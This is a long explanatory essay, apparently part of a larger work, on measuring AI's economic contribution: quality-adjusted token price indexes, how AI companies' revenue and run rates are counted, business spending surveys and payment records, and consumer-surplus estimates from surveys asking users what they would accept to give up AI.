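1. They used data from Demirer and colleagues that sort the models on OpenRouter into tiers by benchmark score, meaning their results on standard tests. In each tier, they took the input price of the cheapest model.
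2. For each pair of neighbouring months, they averaged the price changes across tiers. They used a Fisher index, which combines an average weighted by the earlier month's quantities with one weighted by the later month's. A new top tier joins only in the month after it appears, so the launch of an expensive model doesn't look like a price rise.
3. They chained the monthly changes by multiplying them together. A price that falls by 25% every month, for example, ends the year at about 3% of where it started. The actual trend was a fall of about 97% a year, so that a dollar bought about 35 times as many tokens at the same level of performance.
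4. They allowed for longer answers. Models' answers to benchmark questions were growing 2.2 times longer each year, so a customer needed more tokens to get one answer. Dividing 35 by 2.2 gives about 16, which means that the price of an answer fell by about 94%.

Korinek and McKelvey then applied this index to spending. They estimate that US spending on AI computing rose from $90.5 billion in 2024 to $219.2 billion in 2025. That is growth of 142.3%, or a factor of 2.423, and the rest is multiplication:

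2.423 × 16 ≈ 39

By this measure, the US produced about 39 times as much AI inference in 2025 as in 2024, and growth the year before was almost the same. Model training, which is adjusted separately, grew about ninefold in 2025, and the two together grew by about 2,270%. These estimates also feed into "AI GDP", which treats AI as if it were a separate economy.

The spending in this calculation is an estimate of computing costs, not of what customers paid. Korinek and McKelvey estimated how much electricity data centres used, worked out how many hours each type of chip must have run, and multiplied those hours by rental prices. They had little evidence on how companies divide computing between inference and training, so they assumed an even split in every year. They also had to assume that AI companies' profit margins stayed about the same, because they applied a change in selling prices to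 an estimate of costs.

The amount of computing grew only about threefold in 2025, so a 39-fold rise in output requires each unit of computing to have delivered about 12 times as much as a year earlier. That factor depends entirely on the price index.

The allowance for longer answers looks like the weakest part of the calculation because it comes from benchmark questions, whereas an agent rereads its whole conversation at every step. If the tokens needed for a typical job had grown tenfold in a year instead of 2.2-fold, the price of the job would have fallen by only 71%, and output would have grown about eightfold. That would still be extraordinary, but far less than 39-fold. Zhang and colleagues' estimate that the price of fixed performance falls 71% a year implies the same eightfold growth.

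### Better test scores and better business

The main objection to the index is that a model can do better on tests without being worth more to its users. Korinek and McKelvey accept this, calling the link between benchmarks and economic usefulness uncertain and noting that people use more powerful models than they need for simple tasks.

Suppose the translation agency uses a model to check glossaries, and last year's model already made no mistakes. This year the agency pays the same for a model with much higher scores. The index would show a large increase in the AI output the agency buys, but its glossaries would be no better.

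Many customers evidently choose a weaker model when it is good enough. Demirer and colleagues found that the models used for translation on OpenRouter averaged 0.32 on a combined benchmark index, compared with 0.51 for programming, when the best model scored above 0.7.

Another problem is that the index uses only the cheapest model in each tier. Open-source models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores, yet they handled less than 30% of OpenRouter's tokens for most of 2025. The blogger whoisnnamdi argues in *Tokens Aren't Fungible* that buyers must care about things benchmarks miss, such as reliability, privacy and support. If so, two models with the same score are not the same product. When a cheap open-source model enters a tier, the index can fall by 90% while most customers keep paying the same prices.

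The index can also err in the opposite direction when a new model does a job that no earlier model could do at any price. The customer may gain a great deal, but the index records no fall in price because there is no earlier price to compare. It is hard to say how far this offsets the other errors.

### The price that customers actually pay

Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, fell about 1,000-fold in two years. Yet the average price that OpenRouter customers paid per token hardly changed over 2025. It stayed near $1 per million input tokens and moved between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. whoisnnamdi describes prices as rising that year and suggests that customers were moving to the Claude 4 models after their release in May. The output price fluctuated enough to support either description. Neither includes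 discounts for cached text, which would lower the price customers actually paid.

Both trends can occur together because customers kept moving to better models. Developers of closed models rarely cut an existing model's price and often charge the same for its successor. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, launched at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Estimates of how much AI output has grown therefore depend heavily on which price is used. If spending rises by a factor of 2.4 in a year, dividing it by a steady average price gives 2.4 times as many tokens, while dividing it by Korinek and McKelvey's index gives 39 times as much quality-adjusted output. A firm that moved to each new Sonnet model as it came out saw almost no fall in the price per token. Its gain, if any, depends on what the better model did for its business, which neither calculation measures.

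## How AI revenue and AI spending are added up, and why the totals differ

Any estimate of how much AI people bought starts from total spending, and there is no agreed figure for that. AI companies publish accounts, economists survey the firms that buy AI, and payment and routing companies record what passes through their systems. The figures differ widely, mostly because each source counts something different.

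### Recognised revenue and run rate

Recognised revenue is what a company has earned by delivering a service during a period, regardless of when the customer pays. A customer who pays $1,200 in January for a year's subscription adds $100 a month to the seller's recognised revenue. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year. AI companies often quote run rates because their sales grow so fast that last year's total is soon out of date.

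Anthropic calculates its annualized revenue by multiplying its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplying a month of subscription revenue by 12, and adding the two, according to a Reuters Breakingviews report quoted by Willison (2026). Every 28-day period contains four weekends, so the usage-based figure is probably steadier than one based on calendar months.

A fast-growing firm's run rate is well above its revenue for the year. If monthly sales start at $1 million in January and grow by 10% a month, December's sales are $2.85 million and the run rate is $34.2 million, but revenue for the year is only $21.4 million. Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 was about $9 billion, according to company statements that Willison collected. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that the company's recognised revenue for 2025 was $4.585 billion.

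In May 2026 Anthropic announced a run rate above $47 billion, or about $11.75 billion a quarter. It recognised $11.555 billion in revenue for the second quarter, so the run rate fairly described what customers were paying at the time. But revenue over the twelve months to June was only about $19.7 billion, so comparing the run rate with a year of customers' output would overstate what those customers spent more than twofold.

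Companies choose their own formulas for annualised revenue, and the results can be unreliable. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. The earlier figure of about $70 billion would have meant about $17.5 billion a quarter, but OpenAI had taken in $10 billion in its latest quarter.

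### Sales through cloud companies

Many customers buy Claude through a cloud company, which collects the money, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. If a customer pays $100 this way, Anthropic reports the sale gross, recording $100 of revenue and listing the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI reports some of its partner sales net, recording only the share it keeps, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Under accounting rules, the method depends on whether the seller is the principal, which is responsible for delivering the product, or an agent for someone else, and two companies with similar businesses can reach different conclusions about which they are.

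Cloud marketplace fees make a modest difference to Anthropic's revenue total. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through cloud marketplaces, which took about 16% of those sales in fees. The fees came to $351 million, or 7.6% of total revenue. The marketplace share was 48% in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

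OpenAI has told investors and staff that gross reporting inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, and Anthropic replies that it follows the accounting rules for a principal (龙, 2026, *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*). OpenAI is about right on the size of the effect on annual revenue. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would lower its revenue by 6% to 10%, which is $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion at the $65 billion run rate of early September. But OpenAI's run rate was then about $25 billion lower than Anthropic's, so the accounting explains at most about a quarter of the gap between the two companies.

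Gross revenue is the better measure of what customers pay, because it includes the whole $100. Net revenue is closer to what the developer keeps.

### One $100 payment, recorded four times

Adding up the revenue of companies that sell to one another distorts the total much more. Suppose the translation agency pays a software company $100 for an AI translation tool. The software company spends $60 of that on Claude through Amazon's marketplace, and Amazon keeps 16% of the $60, or $9.60. Anthropic spends 55% of its $60 in revenue, or $33, on computing from Amazon. That 55% was its actual share in the first half of 2026. Amazon spends $12.60 on electricity and other supplies. Apart from the two percentages, the numbers are made up.

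| | Revenue recorded | Purchases from others | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | $100.00 | $60.00 | $40.00 |
| Anthropic | $60.00 | $42.60 | $17.40 |
| Amazon | $42.60 | $12.60 | $30.00 |
| Electricity and other suppliers | $12.60 | $0 | $12.60 |
| Total | $215.20 | $115.20 | $100.00 |

Together, the companies record $215.20 of revenue from one $100 payment. If Anthropic reported net, it would record $50.40 and the total would fall to $205.60, though the business itself would be the same. Value added is $100 either way. If Amazon also bought $25 of new chips that year, the chip maker would record another $25 of revenue, even though the chips will be used to serve customers for years.

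Counting only what final buyers pay, or adding up each company's value added, avoids counting a dollar twice. Adding up AI companies' revenue does neither. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) says the coding tool Cursor went from $1 million to $2 billion of annual revenue in 26 months by building on other companies' models. Whatever Cursor paid those companies is counted in both its revenue and theirs. Two unnamed customers reportedly each supplied 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or about $550 million apiece. If they resell Claude inside their own products, the overlap is large.

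### Customers who spend their supplier's money

Revenue can also come from money that the seller or its partners put up. Suppose a cloud company invests $100 in a model developer, which spends it on that company's servers. The cloud company records $100 of revenue even though no user has paid for anything. If the developer instead invests $100 in a start-up that spends it on the developer's model, the developer's revenue is its own money coming back. Commentators call both arrangements circular financing, but the first distorts the cloud company's revenue and the second distorts the developer's.

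Anthropic has many arrangements of the first kind. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell Anthropic computing, own its shares and buy its models. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and may provide up to $20 billion more. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $44.9 billion on Microsoft's over the next seven to ten years, whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older loans, which it can recover by withholding money it owes Anthropic for other business. The chip company Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and finances the rent through notes of up to $42 billion at 9% interest, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

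Those suppliers' sales to Anthropic are therefore poor evidence that anyone finds AI useful. Anthropic's own revenue is better evidence. By June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held $131.7 billion, so it had used up only about $9.4 billion of investors' money. Even if all of that had come back as purchases of Claude, it would be less than half of the $21.3 billion of revenue that Anthropic had recognised since 2023. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at plus $3.9 billion, which makes it hard to argue that investors were still funding its operations by then. Purchases by Google, Amazon and Microsoft are more doubtful evidence, since each gains as a shareholder when Anthropic grows. Some of Google's further funding also depends on Anthropic reaching revenue targets, which gives Anthropic a reason to prefer revenue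 to profit.

Arrangements of the second kind are newer. Peterson notes that OpenAI owns a stake in Thrive Holdings and a majority of the OpenAI Deployment Company, both service businesses, and that the Deployment Company reportedly promises its outside investors a return of at least 17.5%. Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers who will help customers use its models. A customer who gets this help for less than it costs to provide is not paying the full cost of adopting AI.

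Such financing makes revenue weaker evidence of value, especially when the buyer had few other uses for the money. If a start-up receives $100 in cash and spends it on tokens when it could have paid wages, it shows that it values the tokens at $100 or more. If it can spend the money only on tokens, it will accept any use worth more than nothing. Financing weakens inferences from revenue growth even more, because revenue that rises with investors' enthusiasm can disappear when that enthusiasm fades.

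### Selling at a loss

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest independent developers, covered their costs differently in the third quarter of 2026. The Anthropic figures come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and from Nolan. The OpenAI figures come from investor documents that the Wall Street Journal reported and 金融界 relayed in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元* (2026).

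| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth since previous quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss, including staff's share awards | $0.57 billion | at least $13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | +15% | −109% |

The adjusted margins leave out share awards, and Anthropic's also leaves out a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Anthropic's total costs were about $1.03 for each dollar of revenue, and OpenAI's were at least $2.35. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It attributes its third-quarter operating loss mainly to the donation charge and to $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its long contracts. Its net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting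 charge for the rising value of its convertible notes rather than a cost of serving customers.

An AI company can sell tokens above cost and still make an operating loss, because its costs also include research, training new models and serving people who pay nothing. The 73% median gross margin that Zhang and colleagues use implies that paid tokens usually sell for well over the cost of running the model. But heavy users of flat subscriptions can cost more to serve than they pay. At that margin, the $2,180 of tokens that Willison got for $200 would have cost nearly $600 to serve. Subscriptions brought in only $789 million of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or 17%, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), and most subscribers presumably use less than Willison.

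Even when a company sells below cost, a customer who pays $100 expects at least $100 of value. But that doesn't show that the economy as a whole gains from the sale. Suppose the customer gets $120 of value and the seller spends $209, which matches OpenAI's adjusted ratio of costs to revenue. The customer gains $20 and the seller's investors lose $109, so together they are $89 worse off, unless the research included in that $209 produces returns later.

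Low prices also inflate token counts much more than revenue. If AI companies had to double their prices to cover their costs, then with an elasticity of 1.1, token use would fall by more than half but revenue would fall only slightly. Revenue is therefore probably the more reliable figure for this purpose.

The subsidy has been shrinking, at least at Anthropic. Its spending on computing and infrastructure fell from 251% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI's adjusted loss fell from $1.50 per dollar of revenue to $1.09 in a single quarter, although the total loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. A small part of OpenAI's revenue now comes from advertisers, who pay for access to ChatGPT's users, so this revenue doesn't measure how much those users value ChatGPT.

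### What the valuations require

Investors accept such losses because they expect much higher revenue later. Andrew Peterson, of the University of Poitiers, worked out how much revenue would justify the prices that they paid in 2026, which valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March and Anthropic at $965 billion in May. The calculation treats a company as worth the cash it will produce, with later cash discounted because investors have to wait for it and may never get it:

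valuation = sum over years 1 to 10 of [revenue × margin ÷ (1 + r)^year] + (year-ten revenue × year-ten margin × (1 + g)) ÷ ((r − g) × (1 + r)^10)

Here r is the discount rate, g is growth after year ten, and the margin is the share of revenue left as cash after costs, taxes and investment. The first term covers ten years of steady growth from the run rates the companies had announced, and the second covers all later years. Peterson sets the valuation and solves for year-ten revenue.

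If the discount rate is 15%, margins rise from −10% to 25%, and growth is 2% a year after year ten, OpenAI needs $1.321 trillion of revenue in year ten to justify its valuation and Anthropic needs $1.469 trillion, or $2.79 trillion together. OpenAI would produce $330 billion of cash that year. Its cash from later years would be worth about $2.6 trillion at the end of year ten, or about $640 billion discounted to the present. So about three quarters of OpenAI's valuation depends on what happens after year ten.

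If the discount rate is 10% and the margin reaches 40%, the two companies need only $733 billion in annual revenue between them. Their combined revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $27 billion, or $108 billion a year, so it would have to grow about 26-fold in the first case and about sevenfold in the second.

Both figures depend on assumptions, and nobody outside the investment firms knows which ones investors made. The valuations may also be too high, because the newest shares often carry protections that older shares lack. By October, reports mentioned possible values of $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, which would raise the combined requirement to $5.37 trillion or $1.41 trillion, depending on the assumptions. Changing two of them alters the requirement almost fourfold, so valuations are weak evidence even of what investors expect, and no evidence of how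 AI has already affected its users' productivity.

The exercise is more useful for showing who keeps the gains. Peterson imagines that final customers worldwide spend $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036. The two companies would then need 55.8% of that spending in the first case, or 14.7% in the second. They compete for it with the software firms that sell to the customers, the cloud companies that serve them, and developers of free models, who push prices down. In the $100 example above, Anthropic records $60 but keeps $17.40.

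A developer can also help create something valuable and earn very little from it. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments that the biotechnology company Ginkgo ran in its automated laboratory, and the partners reported a 40% cut in the cost of producing one protein system. Ginkgo sells a product based on the work. It is not public whether OpenAI gets a royalty. If it gets none, it earns at most the price of the tokens. So if the two companies miss Peterson's targets, AI may have disappointed, or it may have delivered gains that customers and other firms kept.

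### What firms say they spend

Economists have surveyed buyers because sellers' accounts don't show how evenly spending is spread across customers. For *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) asked senior executives in March 2026 what their firms had spent on AI in 2025 and expected to spend in 2026. They told the executives to include software, subscriptions, hardware, worker training and support from IT staff.

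Average AI spending per employee, weighting firms by employment, was $1,358 in 2025 and is expected to be $2,068 in 2026. Multiplying the 2026 figure by the about 135 million private-sector employees outside farming gives roughly $280 billion.

This total depends heavily on a few very large answers. Before averaging, the researchers lowered every answer above the 99th percentile to that percentile's value. Without this step, the 2026 average would be $3,108, and the same multiplication would give about $420 billion. The adjustment is sensible because one misplaced zero could otherwise change the result substantially, but some of the extreme answers are surely real. More than half of the respondents expected to spend no more than $200 per employee, while the top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800. Firms in professional and business services expected to spend $3,470 per employee, and manufacturers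 nearly $900.

The $280 billion is much more than AI developers receive. Anthropic and OpenAI together were taking in about $108 billion a year, including revenue from households and foreign customers, whom the survey leaves out. Much of the difference must be payments to other software and hardware companies, or the firms' own spending on staff training and IT workers, which no AI company records as revenue. Some of it may also be error, since the answers for 2026 were forecasts and executives may disagree about which software counts as AI. The survey's breadth is useful for studying productivity, because a firm that counts what it spends on tokens but not on training its staff will overestimate its return. Korinek and McKelvey's $219.2 billion for 2025 also differs, because it is an estimate of computing costs.

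### What payment records show

Ramp, a company that handles business cards and bills, can see payments directly. It counts spending on tokens, rented computing, and subscriptions to AI models and coding agents. Ramp says its customers' average monthly spending on tokens grew 13-fold between January 2025 and spring 2026.

Its summer report, which draws on more than 70,000 businesses, found that the median AI-buying firm spent $12 per employee a month, or $144 a year. Among the top 1% of buyers, the median was $7,401 a month, about 620 times as much, according to TechInformed. The Atlanta survey used a quite different method and also found that the typical firm spends very little, with most firms expecting to spend $200 or less a year.

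The highest spenders in the records include both users and producers of AI. A firm that spends $7,401 a month per employee may be a start-up renting chips to build its own AI product. Its spending would then be a cost of producing AI and would appear again in its customers' bills. Median spending per employee was $76 at venture-backed firms and $7 at firms owned by private equity funds.

The two sources seem to conflict on how AI spending varies with firm size. Barrero and colleagues found the largest investments in larger firms, whereas Ramp's median was $23 per employee at firms with fewer than 25 employees and $3 at firms with 100 or more. This is partly because a median is barely affected by the few big spenders that pull up an average. Ramp's small customers also include many start-ups. And when a large firm buys Claude through Amazon, the purchase may appear as one line on its cloud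 bill, which is harder to recognise as AI spending than a payment to Anthropic. Since nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through such marketplaces, payment records could miss a good deal of AI spending.

Ramp says its customers are more "tech-forward" than American businesses in general. In July, 56% of them paid for AI, while the Census Bureau found that 22% of businesses used AI at all. By October, Ramp's figure was 56.8%. Ramp's records omit free tools and employees' personal accounts, so actual use among its customers is probably higher.

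In a note of 30 November 2026, Ramp Economics Lab reported that people still direct and supervise most of the AI that firms pay for. If so, most AI spending also requires staff time to give instructions and check results, and AI bills don't include the cost of that time. If an employee paid $50 an hour spends an hour supervising $10 of tokens, the work costs the firm $60. As agents need less supervision, this labor cost should fall, and the same spending on tokens could then come with a larger gain in productivity.

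### A 2% sample of usage

Much of the evidence on AI prices and demand comes from OpenRouter's records because they show the same customer choosing between rival models, which no developer's accounts show.

The records cover roughly 2% of global use, which is a large sample but not a random one. These customers chose OpenRouter, often because they wanted to compare prices or switch models easily, and the records leave out people who use the ChatGPT or Claude apps.

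The 2% figure is itself a rough estimate. OpenRouter handled 164 trillion tokens in a week in October 2026. If that was 2% of world use, the world total was about 8.2 quadrillion tokens a week, about 25 times the traffic through Google's developer interfaces. That is possible, but no reliable world total exists to check it against.

Token counts and dollar values can also grow at different rates within one set of records. Peterson reports that the cloud platform Vercel, which routes requests in a similar way, found that its customers' token use on OpenAI's models nearly doubled between June and July 2026, while the value of that use at published prices rose by only about 15%.

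| Source | What it includes | What it omits | What it over-represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' recognised revenue | Sales to businesses and households, earned in a set period | Other AI sellers, free use, customers' own staff costs | Nothing on its own, but added to other companies' revenue it counts some dollars twice |
| Developers' run rates | The latest month or so of sales, scaled up to a year | The lower sales of earlier months | Recent growth |
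| Atlanta Fed survey (Barrero and colleagues) | US firms' spending on software, hardware, training and IT support | Households, governments, foreign buyers | Firms with many employees, in the averages |
| Ramp's payment records | Subscriptions, tokens and rented computing paid for through Ramp | Free tools, personal accounts, probably some purchases on cloud bills | Start-ups and firms quick to adopt technology |
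| OpenRouter's usage records | Tokens, models and prices for requests sent through OpenRouter | Chat apps, direct sales, negotiated contracts | Developers who compare prices and switch models |

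## Benefits that users do not pay for

Almost every total in the previous section is based on payments, so it leaves out the large majority of users, who use AI for free. In December 2026, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and just over 100 million paying subscribers, including those on business plans, or about one subscriber for every twelve users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). For *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) searched the card records of 174 million American consumers and found that 2.9% were paying OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI in April 2026, nearly all of them on plans of $30 a month or less.

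Advertisements shown to free users add little revenue. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* puts it at an annual run rate of $1 billion, or less than a dollar for each weekly user.

The amount users spend on a service is a lower bound on its value to them, so the lower bound for a free service is zero. If the translation agency got its 1,000 small jobs done for free, it would gain $5,000 of value a month without adding to anyone's revenue. A free service that nobody cared about would also add no revenue. To tell the two apart, economists have to ask users something other than what they paid.

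### Offering people money to stop

The Stanford-led study *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) measures the smallest sum people would take to go without AI, known as their willingness to accept. It surveyed about 1,500 American users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026, with quotas to match the adult population by age, gender and ethnicity. Each person was asked whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

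Together, the yes-or-no answers show how many users would keep AI at each price, though a single answer reveals little about the person who gave it. In an earlier survey that Collis describes in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, 56% of users would have turned down $1 to give up every AI tool for a month. The share fell to 42% at $20 and 12% at $400.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues fit a smooth curve through such answers. Their equation is equivalent to

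share of users who refuse an offer of p = 1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ m)^b)

where m is the median, the offer that half of users would refuse, and b sets how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises. The average willingness to accept is the area under this curve. If 29% of users refuse $100, for example, the hundredth dollar adds 29 cents to the average. The researchers stop at $500, the highest offer they made.

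The answers already account for what subscribers pay. Someone who gets $50 of value a month from a $20 subscription would save the $20 by giving it up, so they should accept $30 to do so, which is their consumer surplus.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average willingness to accept, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median, per month | $3.39 | $11.40 |
| American users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
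| Consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The number of users comes from a separate national survey, in which the share of adults using generative AI rose from 48% to 56%. The researchers apply that share only to people aged 18 to 64, which leaves out older users. In some places the paper also gives the 2025 median as $2.27, but both figures are very small.

### Average or median

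The March total is a short multiplication, and using the median gives a very different answer:

115 million × $124.50 × 12 ≈ $172 billion

115 million × $11.40 × 12 ≈ $16 billion

Suppose five users would need to be paid $1, $4, $11, $106 and $500 to give up AI for a month. Together they value it at $622. Multiplying the average, $124.40, by five gives that total, while multiplying the median, $11, by five gives only $55. The average is therefore the right figure for estimating a national total, and the median is right for questions about a typical user, such as whether most people would miss AI much. In this example, the typical user values AI at about $11 a month.

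The median supports a cautious lower bound of about $8 billion on the total. If half the users value AI at $11.40 or more, the total is at least half of $16 billion, whatever the other half think and however unreliable the highest answers are. The $16 billion itself is not an estimate of the total, though people sometimes quote it as a cautious one.

### Growth since 2024

Surplus grew by $56 billion between July 2025 and March 2026. Higher valuations would have added $31 billion with the 2025 number of users, and the extra users would have added $19 billion at 2025 valuations. The remaining $5 billion or so comes from the extra users also having the higher valuations.

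The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion by July 2026, up 58% in a year. Valuations had fallen slightly since March, so the number of users must have grown by more than 6% in four months. I don't think the fall in valuations means much.

 Only about 270 people saw each offer in March, so chance could easily produce a small change in the average.

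The group's first estimate was $97 billion for 2024, based on 82.3 million users at $98 a month each. Collis compares this with about $7 billion of American revenue, which Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* identifies as the generative AI sales of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. On those figures, consumers received about 93% of the combined $104 billion. Their share would be higher if the comparison used the companies' profits instead of revenue.

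The $97 billion is the least certain of the four totals. It uses the same $98 average as the July 2025 total, so the apparent growth from 2024 to July 2025 comes entirely from counting more users. The median in Collis's survey was between $3 and $7, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention in a footnote that a survey of 502 people in December 2024 had a median of 52 cents. If that smaller survey is more accurate, the surplus in 2024 was probably well below $97 billion.

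Revenue from consumers has also grown. Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumers supply about 60% of OpenAI's revenue and 20% of Anthropic's. Applied to the two companies' sales in the third quarter of 2026, those shares would put consumer revenue at roughly $38 billion a year worldwide. That is a little over a fifth of the surplus the Stanford group estimates for the United States alone.

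### How much depends on the highest answers

In March 2026, 12% of respondents refused even $500. If each of them counts as exactly $500, they account for $60 of the $124.50 average and $83 billion of the $172 billion total, or nearly half of the estimated surplus.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the $500 limit conservative because some of these people would presumably have refused more than $500. That is fair, but the limit also largely determines the result. The published average and median imply that b is about 0.41, and when b is below one, the average rises without bound as the limit rises. On the same curve, a $200 limit gives an average of about $65 and a total near $90 billion, while a $1,000 limit gives about $200 and $280 billion. The curve also implies that about 17% of users would refuse $500, compared with the 12% who did, so it may overstate the highest valuations.

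Very high valuations can be sincere. A freelance programmer who works twice as fast with AI would be foolish to give it up for $500. Others may have refused because they disliked the question or didn't believe the offer, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show why someone refused.

The sample probably also contains too many keen users. A quarter of respondents had a paid subscription, including those their employer paid for. If the same were true of all users, about 14% of American adults would be subscribers, almost five times the share in the card records. Employers' plans and smaller AI companies explain some of that gap, but people who answer online surveys for money are likely to be online more than most. The researchers take the number of users from elsewhere, which corrects the headcount but not how heavily each person uses AI. Intensity of use matters because regular users' median valuation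 was $36.90 a month higher than that of infrequent users.

### Being paid to stop and paying to start

People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, because they dislike losses and because their income limits what they can pay but not what they can ask for. *What AI is actually worth*, a blog post by stevenc81, cites a review of many goods in which the amount people demanded averaged about seven times the amount they would pay. Dividing $172 billion by seven gives about $25 billion, which is also the post's final estimate, with a range of $5 billion to $60 billion.

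Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that willingness to accept is the appropriate measure for something people already have. It does measure what users would lose if AI disappeared. But the usual definition of consumer surplus, including the Stanford lab's own, is based on what people would pay, and $172 billion is probably much too high an estimate of that. How much too high is unclear, because a ratio averaged over very different goods may not hold for chatbots.

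stevenc81 also asks why 94% of ChatGPT's weekly users decline to pay $20 a month for something supposedly worth $124.50, and concludes that the survey and the behaviour can't both be right. They can. A subscription buys only the difference between the paid version and the free one. Someone who values AI at $100 a month, and gets $90 of that for nothing, has no reason to pay $20 for the last $10.

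Free rivals have a similar effect. Suppose someone would value either of two identical chatbots at $50 if it were the only one available. They lose nothing if one disappears, but lose $50 of value if both do. Card records suggest that the real services are fairly interchangeable. Egan and colleagues find that consumers have much weaker preferences for particular providers than for AI overall, and each big provider keeps only 20% to 45% of its subscribers for a year. The value of ChatGPT alone could therefore be small even if the value of all AI tools is large.

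For this reason the Stanford question covers every AI tool at once. stevenc81 would still cut the estimate by about half because users could go back to search engines, Wikipedia and colleagues. But a respondent who could manage well with those should already have accepted a low offer, so the cut counts the same alternatives twice. The cut would be justified only if respondents forgot about these alternatives. The one-month period could also skew the answers in either direction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that many people could put off a task for a month but not for a year. Over a year, though, people would also find better ways to manage without AI.

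### Use at work

Almost half of the March respondents used AI for their jobs, and their median valuation was $9.10 a month higher than that of otherwise similar users. Some of this value goes to the worker. A translator who finishes a dull glossary in one hour instead of three, and is less busy for the other two, gains something the agency doesn't. If the translator instead uses those two hours to finish another job, the agency gains the sale, and the translator may ask for a high sum to give up AI only to avoid looking slow without it.

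Adding the survey's total to an estimate of what businesses gain would therefore count part of the benefit twice. Subtracting $9.10 from the $124.50 average wouldn't fix this, because $9.10 is a difference in medians, and the effect on the average could be far larger.

### Answers with nothing at stake

No one in the AI surveys had to give anything up. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) describes earlier work in which some of the same researchers enforced participants' choices. In a study of Facebook, they did this for one in every 200 participants, checking whether those people stayed off Facebook for 30 days and paying only those who did. For phone cameras, they covered the lenses with signed tape that broke if peeled off.

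Valuations of Facebook were 3.5 times as high when the choice had real stakes as when it was hypothetical, according to Collis. Hypothetical answers can be too high because a person who refuses an imaginary $500 gives up no money, or too low because a person who accepts an imaginary $10 doesn't have to spend a month without Facebook. One product's result doesn't justify multiplying the AI figures by 3.5, but it does mean we can't assume that real stakes would lower them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that any such bias should be similar in each survey, which makes the growth in surplus more reliable than its level.

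*PRISM-X* (2026) used real stakes to study the opposite question of how much people would pay for AI. Participants talked to four AI assistants and named the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each. The researchers then picked one assistant at random, and only those who had bid at least its cost got access, at cost. The bid determined whether a person bought the subscription but not the price, so participants had no reason to name a false figure. A national survey that used both this method and real payments for giving up AI would settle much of the argument about the factor of seven.

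### What surplus implies for productivity

Surplus is a benefit to users, not a measure of output, so surplus and productivity can each grow without the other. The Dangerous Economist's *AI’s Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025) quotes examples from Collis and Brynjolfsson, including tutoring a child in algebra and automating a birthday invitation. Both make a household better off without changing what any business produces per hour.

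Free AI can reduce measured output. If a customer who used to pay a translation agency $50 to translate a letter now uses a free chatbot, the customer gains up to $50 and the agency loses a sale. The agency's staff also work fewer hours, so its productivity may hardly change.

Free AI tools can raise productivity at work without any spending. An agency whose staff use free chatbots to finish more translations has higher value added but spends nothing on AI. A study that compares firms by their AI spending would count the agency as a firm that doesn't use AI, and would therefore underestimate how useful AI is.

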